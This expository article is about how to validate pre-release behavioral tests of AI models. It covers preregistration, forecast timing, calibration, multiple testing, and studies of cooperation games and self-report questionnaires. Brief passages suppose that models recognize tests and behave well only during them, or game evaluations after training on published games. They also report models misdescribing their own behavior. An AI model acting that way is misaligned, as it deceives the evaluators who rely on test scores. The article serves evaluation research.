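# Prospective, preregistered and temporal validation of AI behavioral measures

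## Measures, outcomes and the timing of predictions

A behavioral measure of an AI model is a fixed procedure for scoring the model's behavior in a test. Developers and outside evaluators run such tests before a model's release, largely to predict how it will act afterwards, among users and software that the test did not include. Checking empirically whether the score predicts that behavior is called validation, a term psychologists use for the same work on aptitude tests. One difficulty in validating measures of AI models is that researchers can study real-world use only for models that have already been released, not for the one a company is about to release.

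Measures of cooperation show the difficulty. Suppose a language model plays many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates in 70% of them. A company plans to use the model next year as an agent that buys supplies and negotiates with sellers. What can the company infer from the 70%?

### The game and the job

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) includes a version that is closer to purchasing than the best-known story, about two arrested robbers. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each can keep their cap or give it to the other. If a player's own cap is worth 1 to them, the other's cap 2, both caps 3, and no cap 0, Bill does better by keeping his cap whatever Rose does. He gets 3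 instead of 2 if she gives hers away, and 1 instead of 0 if she keeps it. The same is true for Rose. But if both keep their caps, they get 1 each, while a swap would give them 2 each.

A game is a prisoner's dilemma if its payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, where T (temptation) is the payoff for a lone defector, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (sucker) for a lone cooperator. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves, which gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

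Repetition also makes the 70% harder to interpret. A model that copies its partner's last move will almost always cooperate with a partner that always cooperates and almost never with one that always defects, so the rate depends on both the model and its test partners. Models with different patterns of defection can also have the same average. One model might defect in the last three rounds of every ten-round match, while another cooperates throughout seven matches and defects throughout three, and both would score 70%. The company would have reason to worry about the first model only when a supply contract was about to expire.

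Behavior on the job needs to be defined as exactly as behavior in the game. Researchers might choose the share of agreements that the agent breaks after the seller has kept its side, over the agent's first six months of use. That share is then the criterion, meaning the later or outside behavior that the score is supposed to predict. The test need not resemble the criterion. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the example of an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but who may care about something that the score on a block test predicts. They also pointed out that the criterion is not necessarily a better measurement than the test. If a company's records count a broken agreement only when the seller complains, an agent that breaks agreements with sellers who rarely complain will look honest.

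Other criteria would be just as defensible, and they can conflict. An agent that concedes on every price is cooperative towards sellers but expensive for its owner. The descriptions of the test and the job both use the word "cooperation", and this shared word is easily mistaken for evidence that the test predicts behavior on the job.

Researchers need a prediction rule, a formula fixed in advance that turns a score into a forecast of the criterion. A hypothetical rule might predict that the share of agreements a model breaks will be half its defection rate in the game. A model that cooperates in 70% of rounds defects in 30%, so the rule predicts that it will break 15% of its agreements. Without such a rule, the 70% score is compatible with any later behavior, so no outcome could prove the researchers wrong.

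An employer with a rule that works can ignore what the blocks measure, but Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that a counselor usually can't, because people ask counselors to predict behavior in situations where nobody has correlated it with the test. The counselor has to rely on a construct, a general trait such as anxiety that is supposed to appear in many situations. A company that puts a model to a new use is in the same position as the counselor. If it predicts the model's behavior on the job from its behavior in the game by assuming a trait of "cooperativeness", it also needs evidence that the model has that trait.

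A forecast should also be compared with a simple competing prediction, called a baseline forecast. Suppose the company's previous agent broke 16% of its agreements and the new one also breaks 16%. The rule's prediction of 15% was nearly right, but assuming no change, without running the test, would have been exactly right. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls this no-change forecast the previous-rate baseline. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* suggests instead using predictions from a control group of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. A measure that can't beat a sensible baseline may still track something real, but it adds no information to the forecast.

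### Four dates

If the forecast of 15% comes true and the baseline does worse, how much credit the measure deserves depends on what the forecasters could have known. Four dates largely determine this. One is the date the researchers fixed the measure, which includes the instructions to the model, the payoffs, the number of rounds, the partners and the counting method. Another is the date they fixed the prediction, which consists of the rule, the number it produces, the baseline and the scoring method. The other two are the date the model was released and the date the researchers first saw the outcomes.

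Cronbach and Meehl distinguish predictive validity, where researchers obtain the criterion some time after the test, from concurrent validity, where they obtain both at about the same time. These older terms describe when the data were collected, but not when the prediction was made. Researchers could test a set of models in March, record the models' conduct until September, and in October pick whichever formula links the two best. This would count as a study of predictive validity even though nobody had predicted anything. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018), in *The preregistration revolution*, call such a result a postdiction and argue that hindsight bias makes it hard to distinguish from a prediction.

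Putting the dates in different orders gives four designs.

| Design | Order of events | What the forecasters could know about the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | Release, first look at outcomes, prediction | Everything, including which rule fits best |
| Temporal holdout | Rule from earlier models, then a test on later models already in use | Possibly a good deal, though the rule may not draw on it |
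| Outcome-blinded | Release, prediction, first look at outcomes | Whatever has become public since release |
| Registered before release | Prediction, release, first look at outcomes | Nothing, beyond the record of earlier models |

Retrospective validation relates scores to a criterion when the analysts already have the outcomes. It takes little effort and is the natural way to find out whether a measure is worth pursuing. Its weakness is that the analysts can try several rules, or several versions of the game, and keep the one that works.

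A temporal holdout removes part of that freedom. The researchers fit the rule on earlier models and test it, unchanged, on later ones. This is called temporal validation, a term also used in clinical practice, where the later cases are patients. It is a real test because the later models weren't used to fit the rule. But the time split applies only to the data, and the researchers may do all of the work in one afternoon, long after the later models came into use. What they have read about those models can then influence their choice of measure or cut-off date, even if they use no later outcomes to fit the rule.

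Outcome-blinded forecasts are made after release but before the forecasters look at the outcomes. Williams and colleagues use the term for their forecasts about GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. Such forecasts are protected from hindsight only as far as the blinding works, and outsiders have to trust that it did. By the time the forecasts are made, somebody at the company is probably monitoring the outcomes, and newspapers may have reported complaints from users. The forecasts also come too late to inform the decision to release.

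When researchers register a forecast before a model's release, nobody has to be trusted not to look at the outcomes, because they do not exist yet. This is prospective validation in the full sense, in which researchers fix their predictions before the outcomes occur and score them afterwards. However, companies often let selected customers or their own staff use a model before the public can, and outcomes from that early use begin before the public release date.

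In all four designs, researchers should fix the measure before they see the outcomes. If they revise it afterward, for instance by dropping the games in which score and conduct disagreed, the study becomes retrospective, even if it has a carefully built holdout.

Dates are useful only if other people can check them. Preregistration makes this possible by creating a time-stamped public record of hypotheses, predictions and analysis rules before researchers see the outcomes. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* also requires researchers to later report every analysis they planned. Otherwise they could register twenty forecasts and publish only the best. The Center for Open Science's *What is Preregistration?* lists four stages at which researchers can register: before the data exist, before anyone has observed them, before the researchers have access to them, and before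 the researchers analyze them for the question at hand. The first stage matches a forecast registered before release. The middle stages roughly cover the outcome-blinded design, and a registered temporal holdout would usually belong to the last. Researchers must explain more at later stages. For example, those who register at the third stage must state who has already seen the data and why that does not compromise the plan.

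A genuine registration can also commit researchers to very little. Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, separates registering a directional prediction, which makes clear what a theory claims, from registering an analysis plan, which limits false positives. A study of a cooperation measure needs both, and its prediction should be specific. The prediction that a new agent will break fewer agreements than the old one has about an even chance of coming true by luck. A prediction that it will break between 12% and 18% of its agreements is easier to prove wrong, because the actual rate could fall below or above that range. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* makes the general point that a successful prediction is more valuable when the registered claim is more specific and falsifiable.

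### Ranking models and getting the rates right

A forecast can be good in one respect and bad in another. As an example, we can apply the invented rule, half the defection rate, to three models that each go on to make 100 agreements.

| Model | Cooperation in the game | Predicted share of broken agreements | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| C | 60% | 20% | 40% |

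Discrimination is the ability of a score to rank cases correctly, whether or not the predicted rates are accurate. The measure's discrimination is perfect on these three models because it ranks them all correctly. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed rates, and it is poor here because every prediction is half the observed rate. *Developing clinical prediction models* treats the two as separate dimensions of performance and says researchers must assess both.

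Whether correct ranking or accurate forecast rates matter more depends on the decision. A company that wants the most reliable of the three models will correctly pick A. A company that rejects any agent likely to break more than 15% of its agreements will accept B, which was forecast to break 10% but breaks 20%. The company could not have detected this error from a correlation coefficient, because doubling or halving all the forecasts leaves the correlation unchanged.

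To compare a forecast with a baseline, researchers need a single number that takes account of both qualities and does not reward dishonesty. The average absolute error can reward it. If a forecaster gives model A's true rate of 10% for every agreement, the average error is 0.18. If the forecaster instead says that A will never break an agreement, the average error falls to 0.10. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true rate.

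The Brier score is a common example. It is the average of (p − y)² over all cases, where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Over the 300 agreements, the actual forecasts score 0.181, while forecasts equal to the observed rates would score 0.163. The natural reference value, as in *Validating and updating a risk model for pneumonia*, is the score from forecasting the overall rate for every case. Here 70 of the 300 agreements were broken, so the overall rate is 23.3% and the reference score is 0.179.

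A forecaster who can't tell the three models apart therefore scores slightly better than a measure that ranks them perfectly. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody knows the overall rate in advance, and a realistic baseline would have to use a rate from earlier models. But the result doesn't depend on using squared errors. The constant forecast also scores better under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily (0.543 against 0.556, where lower is better).

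Doubling the forecasts would correct them all, but researchers only learn that they should double them by looking at the outcomes. The doubled rule is therefore new, and researchers need to test it on new models.

### A changed score and a changed relation

Suppose the invented rule has worked well so far, and the model that cooperates in 70% of rounds did break about 15% of its agreements. Its developer then releases a new version that cooperates in only 50% of rounds, so the forecast under the rule rises to 25%. If the new version does break about 25% of its agreements, the measure has worked as the company wanted, and the lower score reflects a change in the model rather than an unstable measure.

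Validity decay is a decline over time in how well a fixed measure predicts its criterion. Suppose one version of a model cooperates in 70% of rounds and breaks 15% of its agreements. If the next version still cooperates in 70% of rounds but breaks 30% of its agreements, the relation between score and criterion has changed even though the score hasn't. The relation has also changed if cooperation falls to 50% while the share of broken agreements stays at 15%, and in that case the lower score is a false alarm. Only a change in this relation is a loss of validity. Researchers can't detect it from test scores alone, however steady or erratic the scores are. They also need enough outcomes to distinguish decay from chance. With 100 independent agreements and a true rate of 15%, chance alone typically moves the observed share by 3 or 4 percentage points, so an observed 18% is no evidence of decay,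 while 30% would be hard to attribute to chance.

The relation between a test score and the outcome it predicts can change even when the model stays the same. A deployed agent deals with a mix of other agents, called its counterpart population, which can change while the test's partners stay as the researchers built them. If sellers switch to software that bargains harder and breaks agreements more often, an agent that responds in kind will also break more agreements in deployment, but it will still score 70% on the test.

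Some of these changes do less damage than others. If every model's rate of broken agreements doubles, the forecasts are wrong but the models' ranking stays the same, and researchers can refit the rule on recent outcomes. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) says that in medicine, calibration is typically more vulnerable to the passage of time than discrimination. If instead the models that cooperate most in the game become the ones that break the most agreements, a refitted rule would have to predict more broken agreements from higher cooperation scores, and the company would have little reason to expect the new relation to last longer than the old one.

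## Correlating test scores with models already released

Researchers who want to validate a cooperation measure soon have to use models that already exist. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, University of Michigan, 2026) did this with 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model played six economic games, and then teams of agents that all ran on that model wrote scientific reports. The researchers checked whether behavior in the games predicted the quality of the reports.

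### Six games and a shared budget

By default, each game has ten players in two groups of five. In the common-pool game, the ten share 100 tokens and each may take up to 10. Whatever they leave is tripled and split equally among all ten. Everyone ends up with 30 tokens if nobody takes any, but only 10 if everyone takes the maximum. Each token a player takes lowers that player's own share by only 0.3, however, so the player always gains by taking more. The score is the average number of tokens taken. In a second version, a player can also punish a member of the same group by giving up one token to destroy two of that member's.

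In the weakest-link game, players choose an effort from 0 to 10 and earn twice the lowest effort among all ten, minus their own. High effort raises a player's earnings only if everyone makes it. In the collective-risk game, the players must together contribute 100 tokens over ten rounds or face a 50% chance of losing all their savings. In the public goods game, each player divides ten tokens among what they keep, a group pool that doubles, and a global pool that grows by half. The score is the average contribution to the group pool. The printed prompt tells players in groups of five that their group has eight members. If the models received it in that form, the group pool looked less rewarding to them than it was.

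The O-Ring game is named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each player takes up to 10 units from a pool of 200 to raise the quality of their own work, and pays one token per unit. A player's quality is the number of units they take divided by ten. A group's output is 1,000 times the fraction of the pool that remains, times the product of its members' qualities. If both groups reach an output of 50, every player receives 20 tokens. The score is the average number of units taken.

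Kumar and colleagues ran 50 simulations per model and used the six averages as the model's "cooperative profile". For the reports, they set up four teams of two or three agents that worked in sequence on data, modeling, evaluation and writing. The agents could run code, pass documents on and ask an earlier team to redo its work. They analyzed synthetic datasets with known answers, such as ecological data containing an abrupt shift that a good report should mention. The four teams shared one budget of $0.50 to $10, and agents had to finish immediately once only 15% was left.

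The criterion had three parts, each scored from 0 to 1. Accuracy measured whether the report found the true patterns in the data, quality measured its methods and use of numbers, and completeness measured whether all seven standard sections had real content. GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model outside the group of 41, graded the reports. The analysis covers 3,473 combinations of model, task, budget and other conditions, with five runs planned for each.

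### What the games predicted

General capability, rather than cooperation, might explain why a model both plays the games well and writes good reports. To reduce this problem, Kumar and colleagues controlled for three benchmark scores (instruction following, general knowledge and mathematics), model size, and whether the model was a "thinking" variant, which reasons at length before it answers. Capability did not predict cooperation across eight models in the experiments of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, where agents were told to cooperate and lost nothing by helping others.

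The statistical model has two levels. At the first, the average score of model *i* in game *g* is a noisy reading of a true disposition θ, with the noise estimated from the spread between simulations:

observed average ~ Normal(θ, standard error²)

At the second level, the six dispositions predict each outcome along with the run's conditions *x* (task, budget and so on) and the model's ability controls *b*:

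outcome ~ Normal(α + βθ + γx + δb, τ²)

Each coefficient β gives the predicted change in an outcome when a model scores one standard deviation higher in a game and everything else in the equation stays the same. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals.

| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link: effort | 0.019 [0.008, 0.030] | −0.039 [−0.065, −0.013] | −0.096 [−0.146, −0.045] |
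| Collective risk: contribution | 0.002 [0.001, 0.003] | 0.013 [0.010, 0.015] | −0.023 [−0.027, −0.019] |
| O-Ring: units taken | −0.023 [−0.028, −0.017] | −0.162 [−0.176, −0.148] | −0.232 [−0.254, −0.210] |
| Common pool: tokens taken | −0.065 [−0.082, −0.047] | 0.651 [0.597, 0.705] | 0.043 [−0.041, 0.130] |
| Common pool with punishment: tokens taken | 0.020 [0.001, 0.039] | −0.520 [−0.578, −0.464] | 0.311 [0.199, 0.419] |
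| Public goods: group contribution | −0.052 [−0.070, −0.034] | 0.151 [0.108, 0.194] | −0.268 [−0.342, −0.195] |

Seventeen of the 18 intervals exclude zero, so how models play the games does seem to be related to the reports they write. It is much less clear that cooperative models write better reports. Kumar and colleagues say in their abstract that models which coordinate well and invest in team production do better on all three outcomes. But weakest-link effort, their measure of coordination, is associated with higher accuracy and with lower quality and completion. If we count more effort, larger contributions and fewer tokens taken as cooperation, and leave out the O-Ring game, the more cooperative models do better in six of the 14 clear associations and worse in eight, including all four with completion.

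The O-Ring game is the only one whose coefficient has the same sign for all three outcomes, but its score is the hardest to interpret. If all ten players take five units, both groups fall short and everyone loses five tokens. If all ten take six, both groups succeed and everyone gains 14. Players contribute to the team by taking units up to that point, and any extra units are wasted. In their conclusion, Kumar and colleagues describe the models with high scores as ones that "withdraw from joint processes", but players in this game invest in the joint process by withdrawing units. A lower score could mean restraint above six units or a failure to contribute below six.

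The other scores have a related problem. Some of the smallest models chose numbers close to 10 in the weakest-link, collective-risk and common-pool games, which makes them look very cooperative in the first two and very selfish in the third. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these models fail to distinguish between the games. For such models, the profile may reflect little more than a habit of picking high numbers.

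The two largest coefficients in the table, 0.651 and −0.520 for quality, belong to two versions of the same game. Large coefficients with opposite signs often appear when two predictors are highly correlated. A model that takes one standard deviation more in both versions is predicted to be only 0.13 higher in quality, so neither coefficient means much by itself.

In the part of the study closest to an experiment, Kumar and colleagues prompted some agents to reason about what the other agents were thinking. In the games, this moved play slightly towards the best outcome for the group, by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the science task, it raised completion by 0.023 and had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. A developer who raises a model's game score by changing its instructions shouldn't expect the reports to improve as much as the correlations suggest. Kumar and colleagues call their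 result a predictive association, not a causal one.

### How much 41 models can show

The regression has 3,473 rows, but each game score has only one value per model, so the study has just 41 models with which to test whether the games predict anything. From these it estimates coefficients for six game scores and five ability controls. Ten of the models are also closely related, since they belong to the Qwen3 family.

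The intervals in the table are probably too narrow because the outcome equation, as printed, has no term for peculiarities of a model that its game scores and benchmarks don't capture. It therefore treats the 85 or so rows from each model as independent. If such peculiarities made up, for example, roughly 10% of the leftover variation, the standard formula for clustered data would make the intervals about three times as wide. The O-Ring result for accuracy would still hold, but the weakest-link result for accuracy would not.

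Kumar and colleagues did check a different weakness. They estimated both levels together, so the science outcomes could influence the estimates of the game dispositions and make the games look more predictive than they are. When they fitted the levels separately, no coefficient changed sign, though two were no longer clearly different from zero and one became so. They take this as evidence that little leaked from the outcomes into the scores. That seems right for accuracy, where the share of variance explained barely moved (from 30.1% to 29.6%). But for quality it fell from 53.3% to 40.5%, and the coefficient for the common pool with punishment halved. These percentages also include the contribution of the benchmarks, tasks and budgets. Kumar and colleagues don't report the fit of a model without the game scores, which would be the obvious baseline.

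Kumar and colleagues mention no preregistration and no model or family held out of the fitting. They did state one expectation, that models which play closer to the group optimum when punishment is possible would collaborate better in real settings. Models that took *more* under threat of punishment wrote more accurate and more complete reports, and Kumar and colleagues then proposed that sensitivity to punishment mattered rather than the amount taken. This explanation may be correct, but they arrived at it after seeing the data.

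The study also came close to having a holdout. The abstract and the description of the games mention 35 models from ten families, while the final tables cover 41 from twelve. The six extra models are from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families, newer generations of families already included. Researchers could have fitted the equation on the first 35 models and predicted the reports of the other six. The test would still have been weak, because some of the newest models appear in very few conditions. The largest Gemma 4 model appears in six, while one small Granite model appears in 179.

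The practical case for the games is that they save time and money. Kumar and colleagues claim they are up to 44 times faster than the science task and need up to 27 times fewer tokens, but the typical speedup is smaller. One pass through all six games takes a median of 1.5 minutes, against 10.4 minutes for one run of the science task. A reliable profile needs about 20 passes, so it takes about as long as three runs of the task itself. A company interested in only one task might learn more from those three runs, but Kumar and colleagues don't compare the two. The case for the games is stronger if one profile can be used for many tasks.

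### Questionnaires and screening scores

Asking a model how it behaves would take even less work. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested whether the answers predict behavior, using models from 17 developers. Earlier questionnaires had borrowed human personality traits, and may have failed to predict behavior only because those traits don't suit language models. Contreras wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and gave each item to each model 30 times. The answers formed five very consistent scales. The models also answered 20 ordinary user prompts five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the 2,500 responses.

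The average correlation between the models' self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings can't explain a figure this low, because Contreras estimated that a perfect questionnaire could still have reached between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the scale. People rated caution more reliably than any other trait, yet its correlation with self-report was −0.14. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while the raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average. Wordiness had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with 25 models the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of this size would take about 50 models.

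Contreras preregistered the study and lists the departures from the plan. In one departure, Contreras chose five scales after comparing several solutions, although the registered rule would have produced 19. Because of the registration, this study is better protected against hindsight than the Michigan one, but its models had been released before it began.

A questionnaire can look much better if the model can still see its own answers. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, studied 11 models on four tasks: a risky card game, giving in to social pressure, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. They asked about task-specific intentions, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully. They varied the sampling settings, instructions and wording to get about 54 observations per model and task. Their correlations show whether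 one model behaves differently in the settings where it reports different intentions, but not which of two models is more honest, which a buyer would want to know.

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation on the first three tasks was 0.40, about as high as in studies of people. Broad personality questions predicted almost nothing. Kocielnik and colleagues then moved the task to a separate conversation. For honesty the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but for social pressure it fell from 0.47 to −0.07. Averaged over the tasks, the correlation stayed clearly positive for only two of the 11 models. On implicit bias the correlation was negative throughout, meaning that stronger intentions to be fair went with more stereotyped answers.

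Kocielnik and colleagues argue that separate conversations are the relevant test for deployment, because a deployed model rarely has its earlier test answers in its context. The Michigan study ran its games and science tasks separately, so any relation it found can't come from agents matching their own moves in the games.

The strongest association among these studies comes from a test that is very close to its criterion. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, had 20 models answer 524 questions and say, after each one, whether they would keep their answer and whether they would bet on it. A screening procedure borrowed from clinical psychology then sorted the models by whether their confidence was usable. Fourteen passed, three failed and three were unclear. The criterion was how well confidence separated right answers from wrong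 ones, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where ties count as half and guessing gives 0.5.

Models that passed averaged 0.624 and those that failed averaged 0.357, a gap of 2.81 standard deviations. The screening category accounted for 47% of the variance. Much of the gap is due to DeepSeek-R1, whose confidence was almost perfectly inverted, higher for wrong answers than for right ones. It answered 85.3% of all questions correctly, but only 11.3% of the tenth it was most confident about. Without it, the failing group averages 0.520, still below the passing group.

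Cacioli says the criterion is closely related to the screen, since both measure whether confidence goes with being right, and both used the same answers. To address this, Cacioli split the questions in half at random 1,000 times, screening the models on one half and measuring the outcome on the other. The gap shrank to a median of 1.77 standard deviations and never reversed. This shows that the screen works on questions it hasn't used, but both halves used the same 20 models, and Cacioli says the study does not establish that the result extends to new ones.

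### From existing models to deployed ones

Working with released models made these studies quick. Contreras gathered all the answers, responses and ratings in under four weeks. A researcher who registers forecasts before release might need years to collect 41 cases. If the models are open-weight, other researchers can also rerun the same tests on them. Kumar and colleagues give this as one reason for leaving out the leading commercial systems. They also wanted as many different models as their budget allowed, and graders that never scored their own answers.

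Retrospective designs are probably more useful for rejecting measures than for accepting them. If a questionnaire can't distinguish cautious models from reckless ones among 25 publicly available models, there is little reason to expect it to do so among next year's. But a measure that works on existing models may still fail on new ones, because a rule with enough adjustable coefficients can fit 41 models well and fail on the forty-second, particularly if developers change their training methods in between. The O-Ring score looks worth testing on new models, with the direction of the prediction fixed beforehand, but the Michigan results alone would not justify using it to approve a model.

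It is also uncertain whether the science task can stand in for deployment. Kumar and colleagues argue that it has the main features of real scientific work with agents: specialized roles, work that passes from one team to the next, and a limited shared budget. It does seem more realistic than a game with ten numbered players, but the grading is less convincing. A second AI grader's accuracy scores correlated only moderately with the first's (0.59), and on a sample of 50 reports, the first grader's marks differed from human ones by about 0.7 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Contreras's results also give some reason for caution about AI graders. On one scale, which covered how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-reports correlated 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's.

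A bigger difference from deployment is that every agent in the science task runs on the same model and works towards the same report. The purchasing agent from the previous section would deal with sellers who run other software and want a higher price. An agent in the Michigan task has no such counterparty to cheat, though it can still waste the shared budget or hand over poor work.

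## How results come to be fitted after the fact

Suppose game scores have nothing to do with how models behave in deployment. Honest researchers can still report that one of the scores predicts this behavior, because they make many decisions between running the games and publishing a result. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, call these decisions researcher degrees of freedom.

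### Eighteen tests with nothing to find

The Michigan study had six game scores and three outcomes, which give 18 possible correlations. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05, which means that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong less than 5% of the time. If there is no real relation, each test has a 95% chance of being non-significant. If the tests are also independent, the chance that all 18 are non-significant is 0.95^18, or about 40%, which leaves about a 60% chance of at least one false positive.

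The accidental correlation can be large. To work out how large, we can use Fisher's z, a standard transformation of a correlation r:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

When two measures are unrelated across n models, z is roughly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(n − 3). The median size of the largest of 18 correlations is the value that all 18 have an even chance of staying below. Each therefore stays below it with probability 0.5^(1/18), or 0.962. A normal variable has that probability of falling within 2.08 standard deviations of its mean.

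With 20 models, the standard deviation is 1/√17 = 0.243. The largest z is then typically 2.08 × 0.243 = 0.505, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47. So half of all such studies with 20 models would find a correlation of 0.47 or more, positive or negative, even if none of the measures predicted anything. With 41 models, the same steps give 2.08 × 0.162 = 0.337 and a correlation of about 0.32. Contreras's best result was a correlation of 0.40, for wordiness. With five scales and 25 models, chance alone would typically produce a largest correlation of about 0.31.

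Real tests are rarely independent. If the three outcomes were identical, there would be only six distinct tests. The chance of at least one false positive would fall from 60% to 26%, and the typical largest correlation with 20 models would fall to 0.37. For two-sided tests of this kind, dependence between the tests can only lower the chance of at least one false positive. But the expected number of false positives stays at 0.9 (18 × 0.05), so fewer studies have any, and those that do tend to have more of them. When a game "predicts" all three outcomes, the three correlations may reflect a single chance result.

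Dependence between the models, by contrast, raises the false-positive rate. If 41 models from a few families carry only as much information as 20 unrelated ones, a test that treats them as 41 independent models has a false-positive rate of about 19% instead of 5%. With 18 independent tests at that rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 98%.

Researchers can correct for multiple tests by requiring a lower p-value for each. For 18 tests, the simplest correction divides 0.05 by 18, which gives 0.0028. With 20 models, a correlation must then reach about 0.62 to be significant, instead of 0.44, and with 41 models about 0.45 instead of 0.31. The correction is only right if it counts every test the researchers ran or might have reported, and readers often don't know that number.

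### Choices that seem reasonable at the time

In one experiment, Simmons and colleagues had 20 students listen either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental track. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, by birth date, than those who heard the instrumental (p = 0.040). The researchers got this absurd result from real students and real statistics by exploiting ordinary freedoms in collecting and analyzing data. They also simulated 15,000 experiments for each of several such freedoms, starting from two groups of 20 with no real difference.

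| What the researcher is free to do | False positives at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Choose between two related outcomes or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop any one | 12.6% |
| Use the first two freedoms | 14.4% |
| Use the first three | 30.9% |
| Use all four | 60.7% |

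Researchers studying AI models have at least as many choices. They can change a game's payoffs, its length, the partner's strategy or the wording of the prompt, and they have good reason to try several versions because models sometimes misunderstand instructions. If they keep the version whose scores best match the outcomes, the match is partly a result of the search. A model's size, release date, developer, benchmark scores and reasoning mode are also all sensible control variables (covariates), and including or omitting each of the five gives 32 possible analyses.

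Dropping models can change a result especially easily because there are so few of them. Suppose 20 models show a correlation of 0.30 between cooperation in a game and the share of agreements they keep, which is not significant (p = 0.20). One model is 1.5 standard deviations above average in the game and 1.5 below average in keeping agreements. Without it, the correlation rises to nearly 0.5 and p falls to 0.04. Researchers can usually find a reason to exclude such a model easily, such as badly formatted answers or an outdated version, but they might never have looked for one if the model had fitted the pattern.

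Researchers who add each newly released model to their sample, repeat the analysis, and publish once the result is significant also have many chances to find a false effect. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, researchers who started with 10 people per group and tested again after each addition, up to 50 per group, found a false effect 22% of the time.

The choice of criterion matters even more, because it determines what the measure is supposed to be good for. A company's records might include broken agreements, complaints, late payments and canceled orders, any of which could stand for uncooperative behavior. Medical researchers face the same temptation to choose among outcomes after seeing the results. Among 76 clinical trials whose primary outcomes differed between registration and publication, *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* reports that 13 had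 turned a secondary outcome into a primary one and 21 had left out a registered primary outcome.

Even when the outcome is fixed, the scoring method can determine whether a forecast looks good. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study on predicting how often people would share a post on social media. Predictions of whether a post would get at least 10 shares were almost 100% accurate, mainly because few posts did, but predictions of the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variance. Similarly, if agents break 3% of their agreements, a forecast that they will keep every one is 97% accurate but useless for identifying unreliable agents.

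Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that even researchers who run only one analysis often fit it to their data. In the paper's notation, a test on data *y* is T(*y*; φ), where φ stands for all the choices about exclusions, controls and comparisons. The p-value has its usual meaning if researchers fix φ in advance, but if they choose φ based on the data, the test becomes T(*y*; φ(*y*)), and its false-positive rate depends on the tests they would have run on other data.

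Researchers studying cooperation might hypothesize that cooperative models break fewer agreements. If the relation appears only among large models, they can say that small ones don't understand the game. If it appears only among small models, they can say that large ones recognize the test and behave well during it. They might honestly report either result as the one they were looking for. Gelman and Loken give a real example, a study relating men's arm circumference and social status to their views on economic redistribution. Among American participants, the result was not significant with the questionnaire used in Denmark, but it became significant after the researchers removed two questions as unreliable in the United States. Gelman and Loken accept that this decision may have made perfect sense, but it still depended on the data. They add that multiple comparisons matter much less when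 samples and effects are large and measurements are precise. Studies of a few dozen models can seldom count on these conditions.

### Later hypotheses and missing failures

Because of hindsight bias, researchers can form a hypothesis after seeing the results without noticing, especially if their original prediction was vague. In an example from Nosek and colleagues, a researcher predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five health outcomes, and then decides that the one that improved was the most relevant. The prediction that "cooperative models will be better colleagues" leaves researchers just as free to choose the outcome afterwards. A reader who sees only the finished paper can't tell whether its hypothesis came before or after the data.

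Selective publication can produce a false result even if every study is sound. If ten groups each test one useless measure, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets a significant result. If only successful groups publish, readers see the success but not the failures. A company that develops ten tests internally and describes only the one that worked creates the same impression. Nosek and colleagues cite a study by Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits of social science experiments whose plans were on record. It found that 70% of the published papers left out at least one outcome. The papers included 96% of the consistently significant results but only 35% of the null ones.

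### Training on the test

Results can also be fitted after the fact in two other ways, because AI models learn from published text and because developers want them to score well. The prisoner's dilemma has been in print for decades, and any newly published game may end up in the training data of later models. A model trained on discussions of how a game should be played may make the approved moves without being more cooperative in other situations.

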